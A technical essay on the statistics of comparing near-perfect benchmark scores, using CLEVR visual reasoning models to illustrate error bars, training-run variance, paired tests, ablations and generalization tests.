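The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, and the paper's own experiment shows that it often doesn't. Language models had to look up numbers in a dictionary supplied with the task and keep a running total. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet the larger ones kept going for many more steps, a difference that a one-step test would have missed. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that had already made mistakes became more likely to make others. (Models that reasoned in writing before answering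 did not have this second problem.)

CLEVR's score is the accuracy per question, and one question can involve about 20 operations. Under the same assumptions, a model that answers 98% of 20-step questions correctly gets about 99.9% of single steps right. The argument from long tasks therefore applies to a system that relies on many CLEVR-like answers in a row, such as a robot sorting a tray of objects.

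Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, conclude that the right scale depends on how the model is used. They imagine two software engineers who code with AI models. The first checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Her benefit is limited because success can't exceed 100%. The second wants the model to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and gains from every reduction in errors. In their simplified model, halving the error rate takes the same multiple of training compute at any level, roughly 90 times under one well-known scaling law. So going from 2% to 1% error is as hard as going from 4% to 2%, although it adds half as many points to the score.

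The ratio loses its meaning when the test has a noise ceiling. If 1% of the recorded answers were wrong, a model that improved from 98.0% to 98.9% would have removed 45% of its recorded errors but 90% of its real ones. To halve its recorded errors again, it would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers. CLEVR's ceiling is close enough to 100% that this matters little, except perhaps in the last few tenths of a point.

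Changing the scale cannot recover information that the test didn't collect. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam and raised the examinees' average ability until a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation that measures how well the exam orders examinees fell from about 0.55 to 0.28. The drop was the same on bounded and unbounded scales, because examinees with identical answers get identical estimates on either.

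The safest way to report a gain is to print both error rates and the number of questions, as in "from 2.3% to 1.06% of 149,988 questions", so that readers can work out any of the three scales themselves.

### Chance in the choice of questions

A different set of CLEVR questions would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. For most benchmarks this population is imaginary, but CLEVR's generator could actually produce more of it. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions is

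$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 98% accuracy, the standard error is 0.036 percentage points on CLEVR's test set and 0.63 points on a test of 500 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 97.93% to 98.07% on CLEVR and from 96.8% to 99.2% on the 500-question test.

These intervals become unreliable close to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, as if the model could never make a mistake. On 500 questions, the interval extends past 100% for any score above about 99.2%. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson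 interval runs from 96.4% to 98.9% for 490 correct answers out of 500, and from 99.2% to 100% for 500 out of 500.

For scores of 98.9% and 99.1% on CLEVR, the standard error of the difference is 0.036 points, so the gap of 0.2 points is 5.5 standard errors. Chance in the choice of questions would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tests. (Rounding matters here too. With MAC's more exact score of 98.94%, the gap is 4.4 standard errors.)

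### Ten questions about each image

The formula assumes independent questions, but one overlooked object can spoil several of the ten or so answers about a CLEVR image. The design effect measures how much this dependence inflates the variance of the score:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of questions per image and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same image. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of *D*.

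| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Standard error at 98% (points) | Gap of 98.9 to 99.1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.036 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.050 | 4.0 |
| 0.28 | 3.5 | 0.068 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.114 | 1.7 |

The correlation in the third row comes from another benchmark, MGSM, which has ten versions of each school maths problem in different languages. Miller calculated its standard error with and without allowing for this grouping. Allowing for it made the standard error 1.88 times larger, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, and only 1.10 on another reading test. CLEVR's correlation could lie anywhere in the range these ratios imply. The last row shows the worst case, in which a model gets all ten questions about an image right or all ten wrong, which no model near 98% does.

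Anyone with the results for each question can calculate the clustered standard error directly. For each image, they subtract the average score from each of the ten results, add the differences, and square the sum. They then add these squares over all images, take the square root, and divide by the number of questions. Another method is to resample whole images. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent for a test with several paraphrases of each question.

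### Training the same model again

Adding questions to a test reduces only the error that comes from the choice of questions. If an analysis ignores another source of error, a bigger test narrows its intervals without making the result more certain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in tests graded by language models, intervals that ignored the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions contained the true value less often as the data grew. CLEVR's one-word answers don't need a grading model, but scores on it still vary because training is random. A neural network starts from random weights and sees its examples in random order, so a second training run gives a different model and a different score.

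FiLM's validation accuracy over five runs was 97.4% ± 0.4, where 0.4 is the standard deviation between runs. That is about ten times the standard error due to the finite number of questions. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.15 points.

Models with fewer errors than FiLM have less room to vary, so their scores probably vary less. The table below uses two assumptions about this spread. The first gives every model FiLM's standard deviation of 0.4 points. The second sets each model's standard deviation to about 15% of its error rate, the same proportion as FiLM's, which gives 0.16 points for MAC and 0.03 for NS-VQA.

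| Step | Gain (points) | In standard errors from questions | In standard deviations from training, equal spread | In standard deviations from training, proportional spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network to FiLM | 2.20 | 33 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| FiLM to MAC | 1.24 | 26 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| MAC to TbD | 0.16 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| TbD to NS-VQA | 0.70 | 26 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The first two gains exceed two standard deviations under either assumption, so they are probably real differences between the models. MAC and TbD are too close to rank. The conclusion about NS-VQA depends on how much its scores vary between runs, which a few repeated runs would show.

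Repeated training is expensive when the gap is small. To detect a true difference *Δ* between two models with a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, the usual formula for the number of runs per model is

$$N = \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The figure of 15.7 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points. Confirming a gain of 5 points requires 16 runs per model, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires 99. Two models with FiLM's spread and a gap of 0.2 points would need 63 runs each. FiLM took four days to train on one graphics card in 2017, so 63 runs would have taken about 250 days of computing per model.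 With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, nine runs per model would be enough to confirm the same gap.

Training noise often outweighs sampling noise on smaller tests as well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one language model, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores varied by roughly twice the sampling error. Until then, the project had treated any score difference between two training recipes as an effect of the recipe.

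Models that generate text add another kind of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a trained FiLM or MAC network always gives the same answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer adds more than 3 points. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents make programs faster, found that about a third of the variance between runs came from judging the same finished programs again, and the rest from the agents' search for solutions. Differences of a few points between single runs, including those of GPT-6 Astra, were too small to rank the agents.

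### Which questions the models disagree on

The sign test compares two models' answers to the same benchmark question by question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so the test counts only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models were equally good, which one got each of these questions right would be like the toss of a fair coin.

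Suppose model A gets 988 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 980. A leads by eight questions, but those totals are compatible with very different patterns of errors:

| Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 12 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.22 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. In the first row, A solves everything B solves and eight more, which is strong evidence that A is better. In the last row, the models have no failed questions in common, and a lead of eight could easily be luck. An unpaired comparison uses only the totals, so it gives a *p*-value of about 0.15 in all three cases.

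Near the ceiling, there are few disagreements even on a fairly large test. With only 16, the choice of method matters. For the middle row, the normal approximation behind most error bars gives a p-value of 0.045, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the exact sign test gives 0.08.

Pairing usually helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the paired difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. An unpaired comparison would make it 1.4 times as large. Readers who have only the published accuracies can use this as a rule of thumb, though nobody has checked it on CLEVR models. Averaging several answers to each question helps further. When Wang combined averaging with pairing on HumanEval, a programming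 test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

A paired test needs the models' answers to individual questions, which papers rarely include. For CLEVR, the validation set is the obvious place to run one, since its answers are public.

The sign test compares two trained networks and can't by itself show that one architecture is better than another. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. These pairs showed significant differences more often than expected by chance on one question-answering test, and less often on another. So two copies of FiLM trained with different seeds could differ significantly on CLEVR's 150,000 questions, and the test would be correct, because one copy really would be the better network.

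A gain smaller than the spread between runs can still be real. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compared two ways of training a small model on ten splits of the data, with three runs per split. The difference was 0.445 points, a third of the standard deviation between runs. Its confidence interval still excluded zero, because the paper compared the two methods split by split and the difference was fairly consistent. A gap of 0.2 points between two CLEVR architectures could also be real, but showing this would take several matched runs of each architecture rather than a single score from each paper.

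### Picking the best of many results

Error bars apply only to a result that was not selected for being high, and published scores often are selected this way, sometimes openly. The best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so we would expect FiLM's best run to score about 97.9%. Its best validation score was 97.84%. Its headline test score of 97.7% is also above the five-run validation average of 97.4%.

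Such a difference in reporting is harmless when the gain is 2.2 points. But two laboratories could have equally good models near 99%, with scores that vary between runs by a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If one reports a single run and the other reports the best of ten, the second will appear to lead by 0.23 points on average, more than TbD's lead over MAC.

Tuning works in a similar way, because developers try many settings and keep the one with the highest validation score. In MAC's optional memory gate, changing the starting value of one constant moved validation accuracy between 98.7% and 99.4%. Some of that difference is real improvement and some is presumably luck, and a single run of each setting can't separate them. Hudson and Manning showed restraint by reporting 98.94% for the basic model, although their best variant had reached 99.48% on the validation set. Unequal tuning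 is another problem, since authors have more reason to tune their own model than a rival's. Stacked attention gained eight points on CLEVR when a later group tuned it properly.

A tuned model's validation score is slightly optimistic, so researchers usually also test it on a set with withheld answers. This works less well the more often people use the test set. If twenty groups submit models exactly as good as the current best, there is about a 64% chance that at least one appears to beat it at the 5% significance level, and that group is the most likely to write a paper. Because a program writes CLEVR's questions, researchers can check a suspicious record on new questions that nobody has tuned on.

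Within a single study, a correction for multiple comparisons deals with the same problem. The software library *evalci* (2026) compares every pair of models and applies Holm's method to all the results. Holm's method sorts the *p*-values and sets the strictest limit for the smallest. Ten CLEVR models make 45 pairs, so the smallest *p*-value would have to be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimated the noise in its small language models from repeated training runs and then corrected for 15 comparisons, which widened the margin of error by about 60%.

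Published gains are often no larger than measurement error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements from papers whose benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Only MT-Bench appeared often enough for its gains to be compared with its measurement error. Its 17 improvements had a median of 0.17 points on a five-point scale, about the size of that error. This is a reason to start out sceptical of a record set by a small margin, though it doesn't prove that the improvements are false, and CLEVR's exact scoring avoids the noise of a judge.

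### How many questions a small gain needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. For an unpaired comparison of two accuracies, with the same 5% and 20% risks as before, each model has to answer

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. Separating 98.0% from 98.5% takes about 10,800, and separating 98.9% from 99.1% takes about 38,800. CLEVR has enough questions for both. If results on the same image are as closely related as those on MGSM, the first figure rises to about 38,000 and the second to about 137,000, which is nearly the whole test set.

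Comparing two models' answers to the same questions reduces the number of questions needed to detect a small gain. If the better model alone is right on 1.0% of the questions and the other alone on 0.5%, about 4,700 questions can distinguish 98.5% from 98.0%. If the better model is right every time the two disagree, about 1,600 are enough.

A small test may leave no room for a detectable gain. A two-sided sign test can't give a *p*-value below 0.05 unless there are at least six questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. A model that scores 98% on 200 questions makes only four errors, so no later model can show a significant improvement over it on that test, even with a perfect score.

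Low statistical power also exaggerates reported gains. On 500 questions, a true improvement from 98.0% to 98.5% has only about a 9% chance of reaching significance in an unpaired test. To reach significance, the observed gain must be at least 1.6 points, more than three times the true gain. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with a 3-point difference, but models near the ceiling are seldom that far apart.

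For the same reason, failing to find a difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally good. Anyone who wants to claim that they are should decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

### Checking a reported gain

These steps put the cheapest checks first, and many claims fail before the last one.

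1. **Write down both error rates and the number of questions.** Convert the gain into questions: 0.2 points is 300 questions on CLEVR and one question on a test of 500. Make sure both scores come from the same set, with enough decimal places to support the claimed gap.
2. **Check the rival.** A "halved error" may refer only to models with the same kind of training data. Look for the best competing score and for signs that its authors tuned it with equal care.
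3. **Compare the gain with the sampling error.** Use the standard error of the difference, and enlarge it if several questions share an image. If the gain is less than two standard errors, a paired test is the only hope of confirming it.
4. **Find out what the error bar measures.** A "±" can refer to questions or to training runs, and to a standard deviation or a standard error. The author checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state both. FiLM's ±0.4 is a standard deviation between runs, and the standard error of its five-run average is only 0.18.
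5. **Compare the gain with the run-to-run variation.** If the paper reports one run per model, borrow the spread of a similar model. If no figure exists, train the old model twice and see how far apart the two scores are.
6. **Ask how many results the authors chose from.** Compare averages with averages, or the best of five with the best of five.
7. **If the gain is still in doubt, run a paired comparison.** Use several matched training runs of each model, and fresh questions if possible.

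## Comparing architectures that all score near the ceiling

Even when a gain passes all of these checks, it can be unclear which part of the model produced it. Researchers usually find out by changing one part at a time, but near the ceiling most changes barely move the score. Hudson and Manning trained 20 versions of MAC on the full CLEVR training set, and 16 of them scored between 97.6% and 99.5%. When they used only a tenth of the training questions, the same 16 versions scored between 61.4% and 85.5%. The full set has 700,000 questions, which can be enough for a weaker design to catch up with a better one.

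### What FiLM's ablations show

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a model to see what that part contributes. FiLM's image network has four blocks, each of which scales the visual features by γ and shifts them by β, both computed from the question. Perez and colleagues trained 17 altered versions, and 14 of them scored between 95.0% and 97.7% on the validation set. The table shows some of them.

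| Change to FiLM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (average of five runs) | 97.4 |
| No scaling or shifting in block 4 | 96.8 |
| None in blocks 3 and 4 | 96.5 |
| None in blocks 2 to 4 | 97.3 |
| None in any block | 21.4 |
| Scaling only (β fixed at 0) | 96.9 |
| Shifting only (γ fixed at 1) | 95.9 |
| No exchange of information between image positions | 95.3 |

It is reasonable to conclude that using FiLM once is enough, at least for CLEVR with its full training set. But removing γ and β doesn't show that FiLM's mechanism is essential, because the question reaches the image network only through them. Without them, the network does about half as well as the question-type baseline (41.8%), and any design would fail in the same way if it never received the question.

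A fairer test of FiLM's scaling gives the model the question in another way. The version with γ fixed at 1 does this by only adding question-dependent constants to the features. Perez and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the older method of appending the question to the image features. This version scored 95.9%, so the scaling is worth about 1.5 points on CLEVR, not 76.

Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. FiLM's standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, so a single run has to differ from the five-run average by about 0.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Seven of the 17 versions differ by less than that. Chance probably also explains why removing the mechanism from three blocks seems to do less harm than removing it from one.

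Retraining also lets the rest of a network make up for a missing part. Perez and colleagues took a trained FiLM network and replaced every γ with its average over the training set. Accuracy fell by 65.4 points, compared with 1.0 point when they did the same to β. The trained network depends heavily on scaling, but a network trained without it is almost as accurate. Retraining is therefore needed to measure what the task requires, because ablating a network without retraining only measures what that particular network uses.

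Perez and colleagues took the small drops as a sign that FiLM is robust. But an easy test would also produce small drops, and their ablation table can't distinguish the two explanations because it covers only the full training set. Their depth experiments are more informative. A FiLM network with one block scores 93.5%, while one with four blocks and the mechanism only in the first scores 97.3%. The ordinary layers after the point where the question enters therefore add almost four points.

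### Training on less data

MAC leads FiLM by about one point on the full training set. Hudson and Manning also trained MAC, FiLM, stacked attention and the program generator with execution engine on random subsets of the questions:

| Share of training questions | MAC (%) | The three other models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.9 | 73.2–97.7 |
| 50% | 97.6 | 70–93 |
| 25% | 94.3 | 50–77 |
| 10% | 85.5 | 49.0–54.9 |

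On a tenth of the data, MAC is more than 30 points ahead. Its rivals do only slightly better than the question-type baseline. (The 85.5% appears to come from a version of MAC with two optional additions. The basic model scored 84.5%.)

The same method makes MAC's own parts easier to compare. Each MAC cell stores the question words it selects in a control state and the information it extracts from the image in a separate memory state.

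| Version of MAC | Full data (%) | 10% of data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 98.9 | 84.5 |
| One state for both control and memory | 93.9 | 64.7 |
| Different weights in each of the 12 cells | 97.8 | 67.5 |
| Words read in isolation, without their context | 98.3 | 61.4 |
| Whole question in every cell, without selecting words | 80.7 | 65.0 |
| New information overwrites the memory | 98.2 | 84.5 |
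| Memory gate, starting constant 1 | 99.4 | 68.5 |
| Memory gate, starting constant 0 | 98.7 | 84.9 |

Merging the two states lowers the score by 5 points on the full data and about 20 on the subset. Reading words in isolation lowers it by only 0.6 points on the full data, which most readers would dismiss, but by 23 on the subset. Overwriting the memory lowers it by 0.7 points on the full data and not at all on the subset. The subset result strengthens the evidence that CLEVR doesn't need this part of the design.

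Some rankings reverse when models train on less data, so the small-data score does more than magnify differences in the full-data score. Reading words in isolation works far better than using the whole question on the full data, but slightly worse on the subset. The memory gate works best with a starting constant of 1 on the full data, but on the subset a constant of 1 scores 16 points lower than a constant of 0. Training on less data measures how well a design learns from few examples, which may not be what a researcher wants to know, since a question generator can produce as many training questions as needed. That ability matters more for tasks where people have to write the labels.

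The gate results also cast some doubt on the 30-point lead. Hudson and Manning ran the rival models from their original published code, whose settings had presumably been chosen for the full training set. If changing one constant can move MAC's accuracy by 16 points on the subset, a rival tuned for small data might do much better than 55%. Tuning seems unlikely to close the whole gap, but these runs don't show how much of it is due to architecture.

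Scores can also saturate on a smaller training set. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which learns to translate questions into programs without annotated programs. It scores 98.9% after training on 10% of CLEVR, the same as MAC after training on all of it. Distinguishing it from a better model would require an even smaller subset, and each new subset size requires retraining every model.

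### Training time, question types and reasoning steps

Training time can distinguish models that end up with similar scores, and researchers usually record it. MAC reached about 95.5% after three epochs (full passes through the training questions), while the Relation Network needed roughly 125 to reach the same score. MAC passed FiLM's 97.7% after six epochs and 9.5 hours, while FiLM took 80 epochs and four days.

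The second comparison is somewhat biased in MAC's favor. Perez and colleagues stopped training FiLM after eighty epochs, but it had made most of its progress much earlier. The two groups also used different graphics cards. A fairer comparison would run both models on the same hardware and measure how long each takes to reach a score that both reach easily, such as 95%. Hudson and Manning's learning curves make this possible because they average ten runs of each model on identical cards.

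Comparing accuracy by question type requires no extra experiments if the figures are already published. MAC beats FiLM by 1.2 points overall, but by 2.8 points on counting (97.1% against 94.3%) and 2.3 on comparing numbers of objects. On the remaining types the gap is 0.4. The order can also change by question type. The program generator with execution engine scores lower than FiLM overall but higher on comparing numbers (98.7% against 96.8%).

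Even two versions of one model can have nearly equal overall scores but different weaknesses. FiLM scores 97.7% with image features from a network pretrained to classify photographs, and 97.6% when it learns from raw pixels. On questions that compare numbers, the raw-pixel version is 3.4 points worse. But each question type has fewer questions than the whole test, and with five types, one may show a gap by chance.

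Individual errors reveal details that scores leave out. In one scene, FiLM correctly counted one grey object and two cyan ones but then answered that there were as many grey objects as cyan ones, an error that better perception would not have prevented.

CLEVR's programs allow a finer split, by the size of the effective question, which is the number of reasoning steps a question really needs. To find it, Johnson and colleagues cut operations from the program, starting with the innermost, and check whether the answer stays the same. In this way they shorten the question about the cube behind the cylinder from seven operations to four. (They relax the rule that a description must fit exactly one object, because otherwise the shortened programs would fail.)

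The original CLEVR paper found large differences with splits of this kind. Stacked attention correctly answered 92% of attribute questions that involved two spatial relations in a row, but only 74% when the two relations were on separate branches that the model had to combine. Some spatial questions also have a shortcut. For example, a model can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" by looking in the lower half of the picture. Stacked attention did worse on questions without such shortcuts.

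The results tables for FiLM, MAC and NS-VQA don't split accuracy by effective size, although doing so could reveal differences that overall scores near the ceiling hide. Suppose 5% of the questions need very long chains of reasoning. A model that gets 80% of these and 99% of the other questions right would score 98.05% overall, while a model that gets 99% of both right would score 99%. The models would differ by 19 points on the long-chain questions but by less than one point overall. Checking for such a gap requires no retraining, but it requires each model's individual answers, along with the programs and scene graphs, which are public for the validation set.

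Another option is to change what the test images contain. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a dozen image networks all scored 100% on familiar CLEVR-style images but between 25% and 99% on unfamiliar combinations.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The size of a gap between two models' scores means little if they had different help. On CLEVR, the best-known kind of help is program supervision. Santoro and colleagues declined to compare the Relation Network's 95.5% directly with the 96.9% scored by a model trained on 700,000 functional programs.

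Help from program annotations is easy to overlook. In their results table, Kamath and colleagues mark NS-VQA as using program annotations and leave MDETR unmarked. But they explain in the appendix that they used CLEVR's functional programs to work out which objects each question mentions and which words refer to them, and then trained MDETR on this information. MDETR never had to produce a program, but it learned from annotations derived from the programs of the whole training set, while NS-VQA needed only 270 programs.

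NS-VQA also had the advantage of its 4,000 annotated scenes and hand-written reasoning steps. Yi and colleagues report that its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points between repeated experiments, so its 0.9-point lead over MAC is unlikely to be luck. The cause of the lead is less clear, because the two models differ in vision, training data and reasoning. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, nevertheless treats NS-VQA's 99.8% accuracy as evidence that explicit symbolic structure helps in clean visual domains, although it says its table isn't meant to rank models.

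An older result supports the survey's interpretation. Santoro and colleagues also trained the Relation Network on exact lists of each scene's objects, with their colours, shapes and coordinates, so it needed no vision. It scored 96.4%, while NS-VQA scored 99.8% even though it had to extract its own list from the image. Better vision therefore can't explain NS-VQA's lead over the Relation Network. The hand-written reasoning and annotated programs probably can, but the comparison with MAC remains unsettled because nobody tested MAC on the same lists.

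Pretrained image features can also raise a model's score. They made almost no difference to FiLM's overall score, but changing only the features raised OCCAM's from 97.9% to 99.4%, so researchers can't assume the effect will be small for a new model.

Comparisons also depend on the choice of baseline. Of the published scores for stacked attention, Hudson and Manning list 73.2%, while Perez and colleagues list the 76.6% that Santoro and colleagues got by tuning it. The untuned version did so badly at comparing attributes that the CLEVR paper wrongly suggested its attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once. After tuning, it scored 75.4% on the same type of question.

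Santoro and colleagues credit their relation module with raising accuracy on CLEVR from 68.5% to 95.5%, a gain of 27 points. Against their own tuned baseline, the gain is 19 points, which is still large. The other eight points came from tuning the baseline. Near the ceiling, where a paper's main result may be a one-point gain, a difference of eight points could reverse almost any ranking.

### Does visual reasoning need a special architecture?

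Much of the interest in CLEVR came from a dispute about whether compositional reasoning has to be built into a model's structure. In their 2017 paper on program generation, Johnson and colleagues argued that this might be necessary because models that map inputs directly to outputs tend to learn a dataset's biases instead of learning to reason.

Santoro and colleagues made a similar case for comparing objects in pairs. They built a simpler benchmark, Sort-of-CLEVR, with six flat shapes in different colours and questions in a fixed code to rule out language as the obstacle. An image network with a relation module scored above 94% both on questions about single objects and on those about relations between objects. The same network with ordinary layers in place of the module did as well on single objects but reached only 63% on relations. They concluded that models without a dedicated relational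 component struggle with such tasks and may be unable to do them.

FiLM has no modules for particular operations and no pairwise comparison, yet it scored higher than models with either. One ablation especially weakens the case for pairwise comparison. When Perez and colleagues removed every layer that could pass information between positions in the image, as well as the coordinates, the model still scored 95.3%, about the same as the Relation Network. This is probably because the pretrained features for each position already contain some information about its surroundings.

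Malinowski and Doersch (2018), in *The Visual QA Devil in the Details*, looked for what the successful models had in common. Malinowski also co-wrote the Relation Network paper. They built a plain network that copies the question to every cell of the image grid, processes each cell through four simple layers and adds up the results. They then moved the question to after those four layers, and made the same change in a relation network that also had an attention step.

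| Model | Question added early (%) | Question added late (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.5 | 58.0 |
| Relation network with attention | 98.8 | 57.2 |

Adding the question early raises the score by about 40 points in either model. The relation module and the attention step together add 3.3 points, and only if the question comes early. The timing explains much of the jump in scores in 2017, because FiLM and the Relation Network both add the question early and stacked attention does not. Papers that introduced a new reasoning module also changed when the question was added, but the improvement was attributed to the module.

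Still, the module's 3.3-point gain removes almost three quarters of the plain network's errors. The plain network matches the original Relation Network's overall score of 95.5% but does much worse on comparing numbers, at 84.7% against 93.6%. Special structure seems to help with the questions a general design still gets wrong, and this is hard to see in a total score.

An architecture that suits CLEVR may not suit many other datasets. *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models* (Shrestha et al., 2019) tested the same algorithms on synthetic scenes and on photographs. It gave every model the same kind of visual features from an object detector, so that differences in vision would not affect the comparison. BAN, UpDn and QCG came from research on photographs, MAC and the Relation Network came from research on CLEVR, and the paper introduced RAMEN. The CLEVR-Humans scores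 are for models without extra training on human-written questions.

| Algorithm | CLEVR (%) | CLEVR-Humans (%) | VQA v2.0, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.0 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| RAMEN | 96.9 | 57.9 | 66.0 |
| Relation Network | 96.0 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| BAN | 90.8 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| UpDn | 80.0 | 54.5 | 64.6 |
| QCG | 46.7 | 28.1 | 57.1 |

MAC ranks first on CLEVR but last on the photographs in VQA v2.0, while BAN ranks fourth on CLEVR and first on VQA v2.0. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.14, so for these six models, a high rank on CLEVR doesn't predict rank on VQA v2.0. MAC also falls to fifth when people write the questions about CLEVR's images.

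RAMEN comes second in all three columns with a simple design. It joins the question to the features of each detected region, passes them through a shared network, and then uses a recurrent network to process the results one region at a time. It has no attention or reasoning cells. Without the early joining, its CLEVR score drops by 19 points, which fits what Malinowski and Doersch had found a year earlier. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that some leading architectures were probably over-engineered to exploit the biases of the domain in which they were first tested.

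This conclusion calls for some caution. Standardizing the features meant rebuilding the input layers of MAC and the Relation Network, whereas the three photograph models already worked with detected regions. MAC lost only about a point on CLEVR as a result, but its 50.2% on CLEVR-Humans is seven points below the figure in the original MAC paper. The authors also had more reason to tune RAMEN than its rivals. These problems would not easily explain a fall from first place to last, with 13 points between MAC and BAN on photographs, but they do make the exact order in the middle of the table less certain.

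Transformers, the general-purpose networks behind today's language models, further weakened the case for special architectures. MDETR, a transformer model, scores 99.7% on CLEVR, but the task knowledge that earlier models built into their architectures is now in its training procedure and answer format. When Kamath and colleagues skipped the first training stage, in which the model learns to locate the objects that a question mentions, accuracy fell to 68.2%, about the level of stacked attention in 2016. When they replaced its separate outputs for numbers, yes-or-no answers and attributes with a single output, accuracy fell to 90.1%.

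Vision-language models, which take images and text and were not built for one benchmark, need less of this help. According to *NePTune* (2025), the general model InternVL2.5 scores 90.25% on CLEVR without any training for the task, about two points below the human baseline. CLEVR has been public since 2016, so similar questions may well have been in the model's training data. NePTune combines this model with programs that split a question into steps, which raises the score to 92.65%. ViperGPT, an earlier system that also answers questions by writing programs, scores 36.05%. In this comparison, explicit reasoning steps add 2.4 points to InternVL2.5's score, but most of the accuracy comes from the general model.

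## Checking what a near-perfect score stands for

FiLM answers 98.3% of CLEVR-style questions correctly when cubes and cylinders have the same colours as in training. When the two shapes swap colours, its accuracy falls to 75.6%, although the questions are of the same kind and no harder for a person. An ordinary CLEVR score can't reveal this weakness, because the training and test data come from the same generator with the same settings.

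Researchers look for such weaknesses by keeping the task the same, changing one thing that the training data held fixed, and measuring how far accuracy falls. FiLM, MAC, NS-VQA, TbD and MDETR all lose more than 20 points on at least one such test, though some of these drops reflect weaknesses in vision or language more than in reasoning.

### What a fair test needs

To test whether a model understands the phrase "the same size as", a researcher could write questions that use it in a position where it never occurred in training. A low score on these questions would not prove much by itself, because they might be longer or harder than the average CLEVR question. She also needs a control set of familiar questions of the same length and type, so that she can measure the drop in score between the two sets.

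Each changed question still needs a definite right answer, which CLEVR's functional programs can supply. The researcher should also calculate the accuracy expected from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about 50%, a model that gets 66% is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. She should train several copies of each model, because copies with the same CLEVR score can differ a great deal on the changed test.

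Many of these tests measure systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts seen in training. For example, a child who knows red balls and blue cubes can recognize a red cube without being taught. Bahdanau and colleagues take the idea from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who in 1988 described this ability as characteristic of human thought.

### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

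CoGenT, the CLEVR variant with unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour, has two conditions. In condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. A model trained on condition A has therefore seen every shape and every colour, but not some combinations, such as a red cube.

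Perez and colleagues trained FiLM on condition A and compared it with two earlier models. They then fine-tuned the models on 30,000 examples from condition B.

| Model | Old colours (%) | Swapped colours (%) | Swapped, after fine-tuning (%) | Old, after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Program generator with execution engine | 96.6 | 73.7 | 92.7 | 76.1 |
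| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 96.9 | 80.8 |

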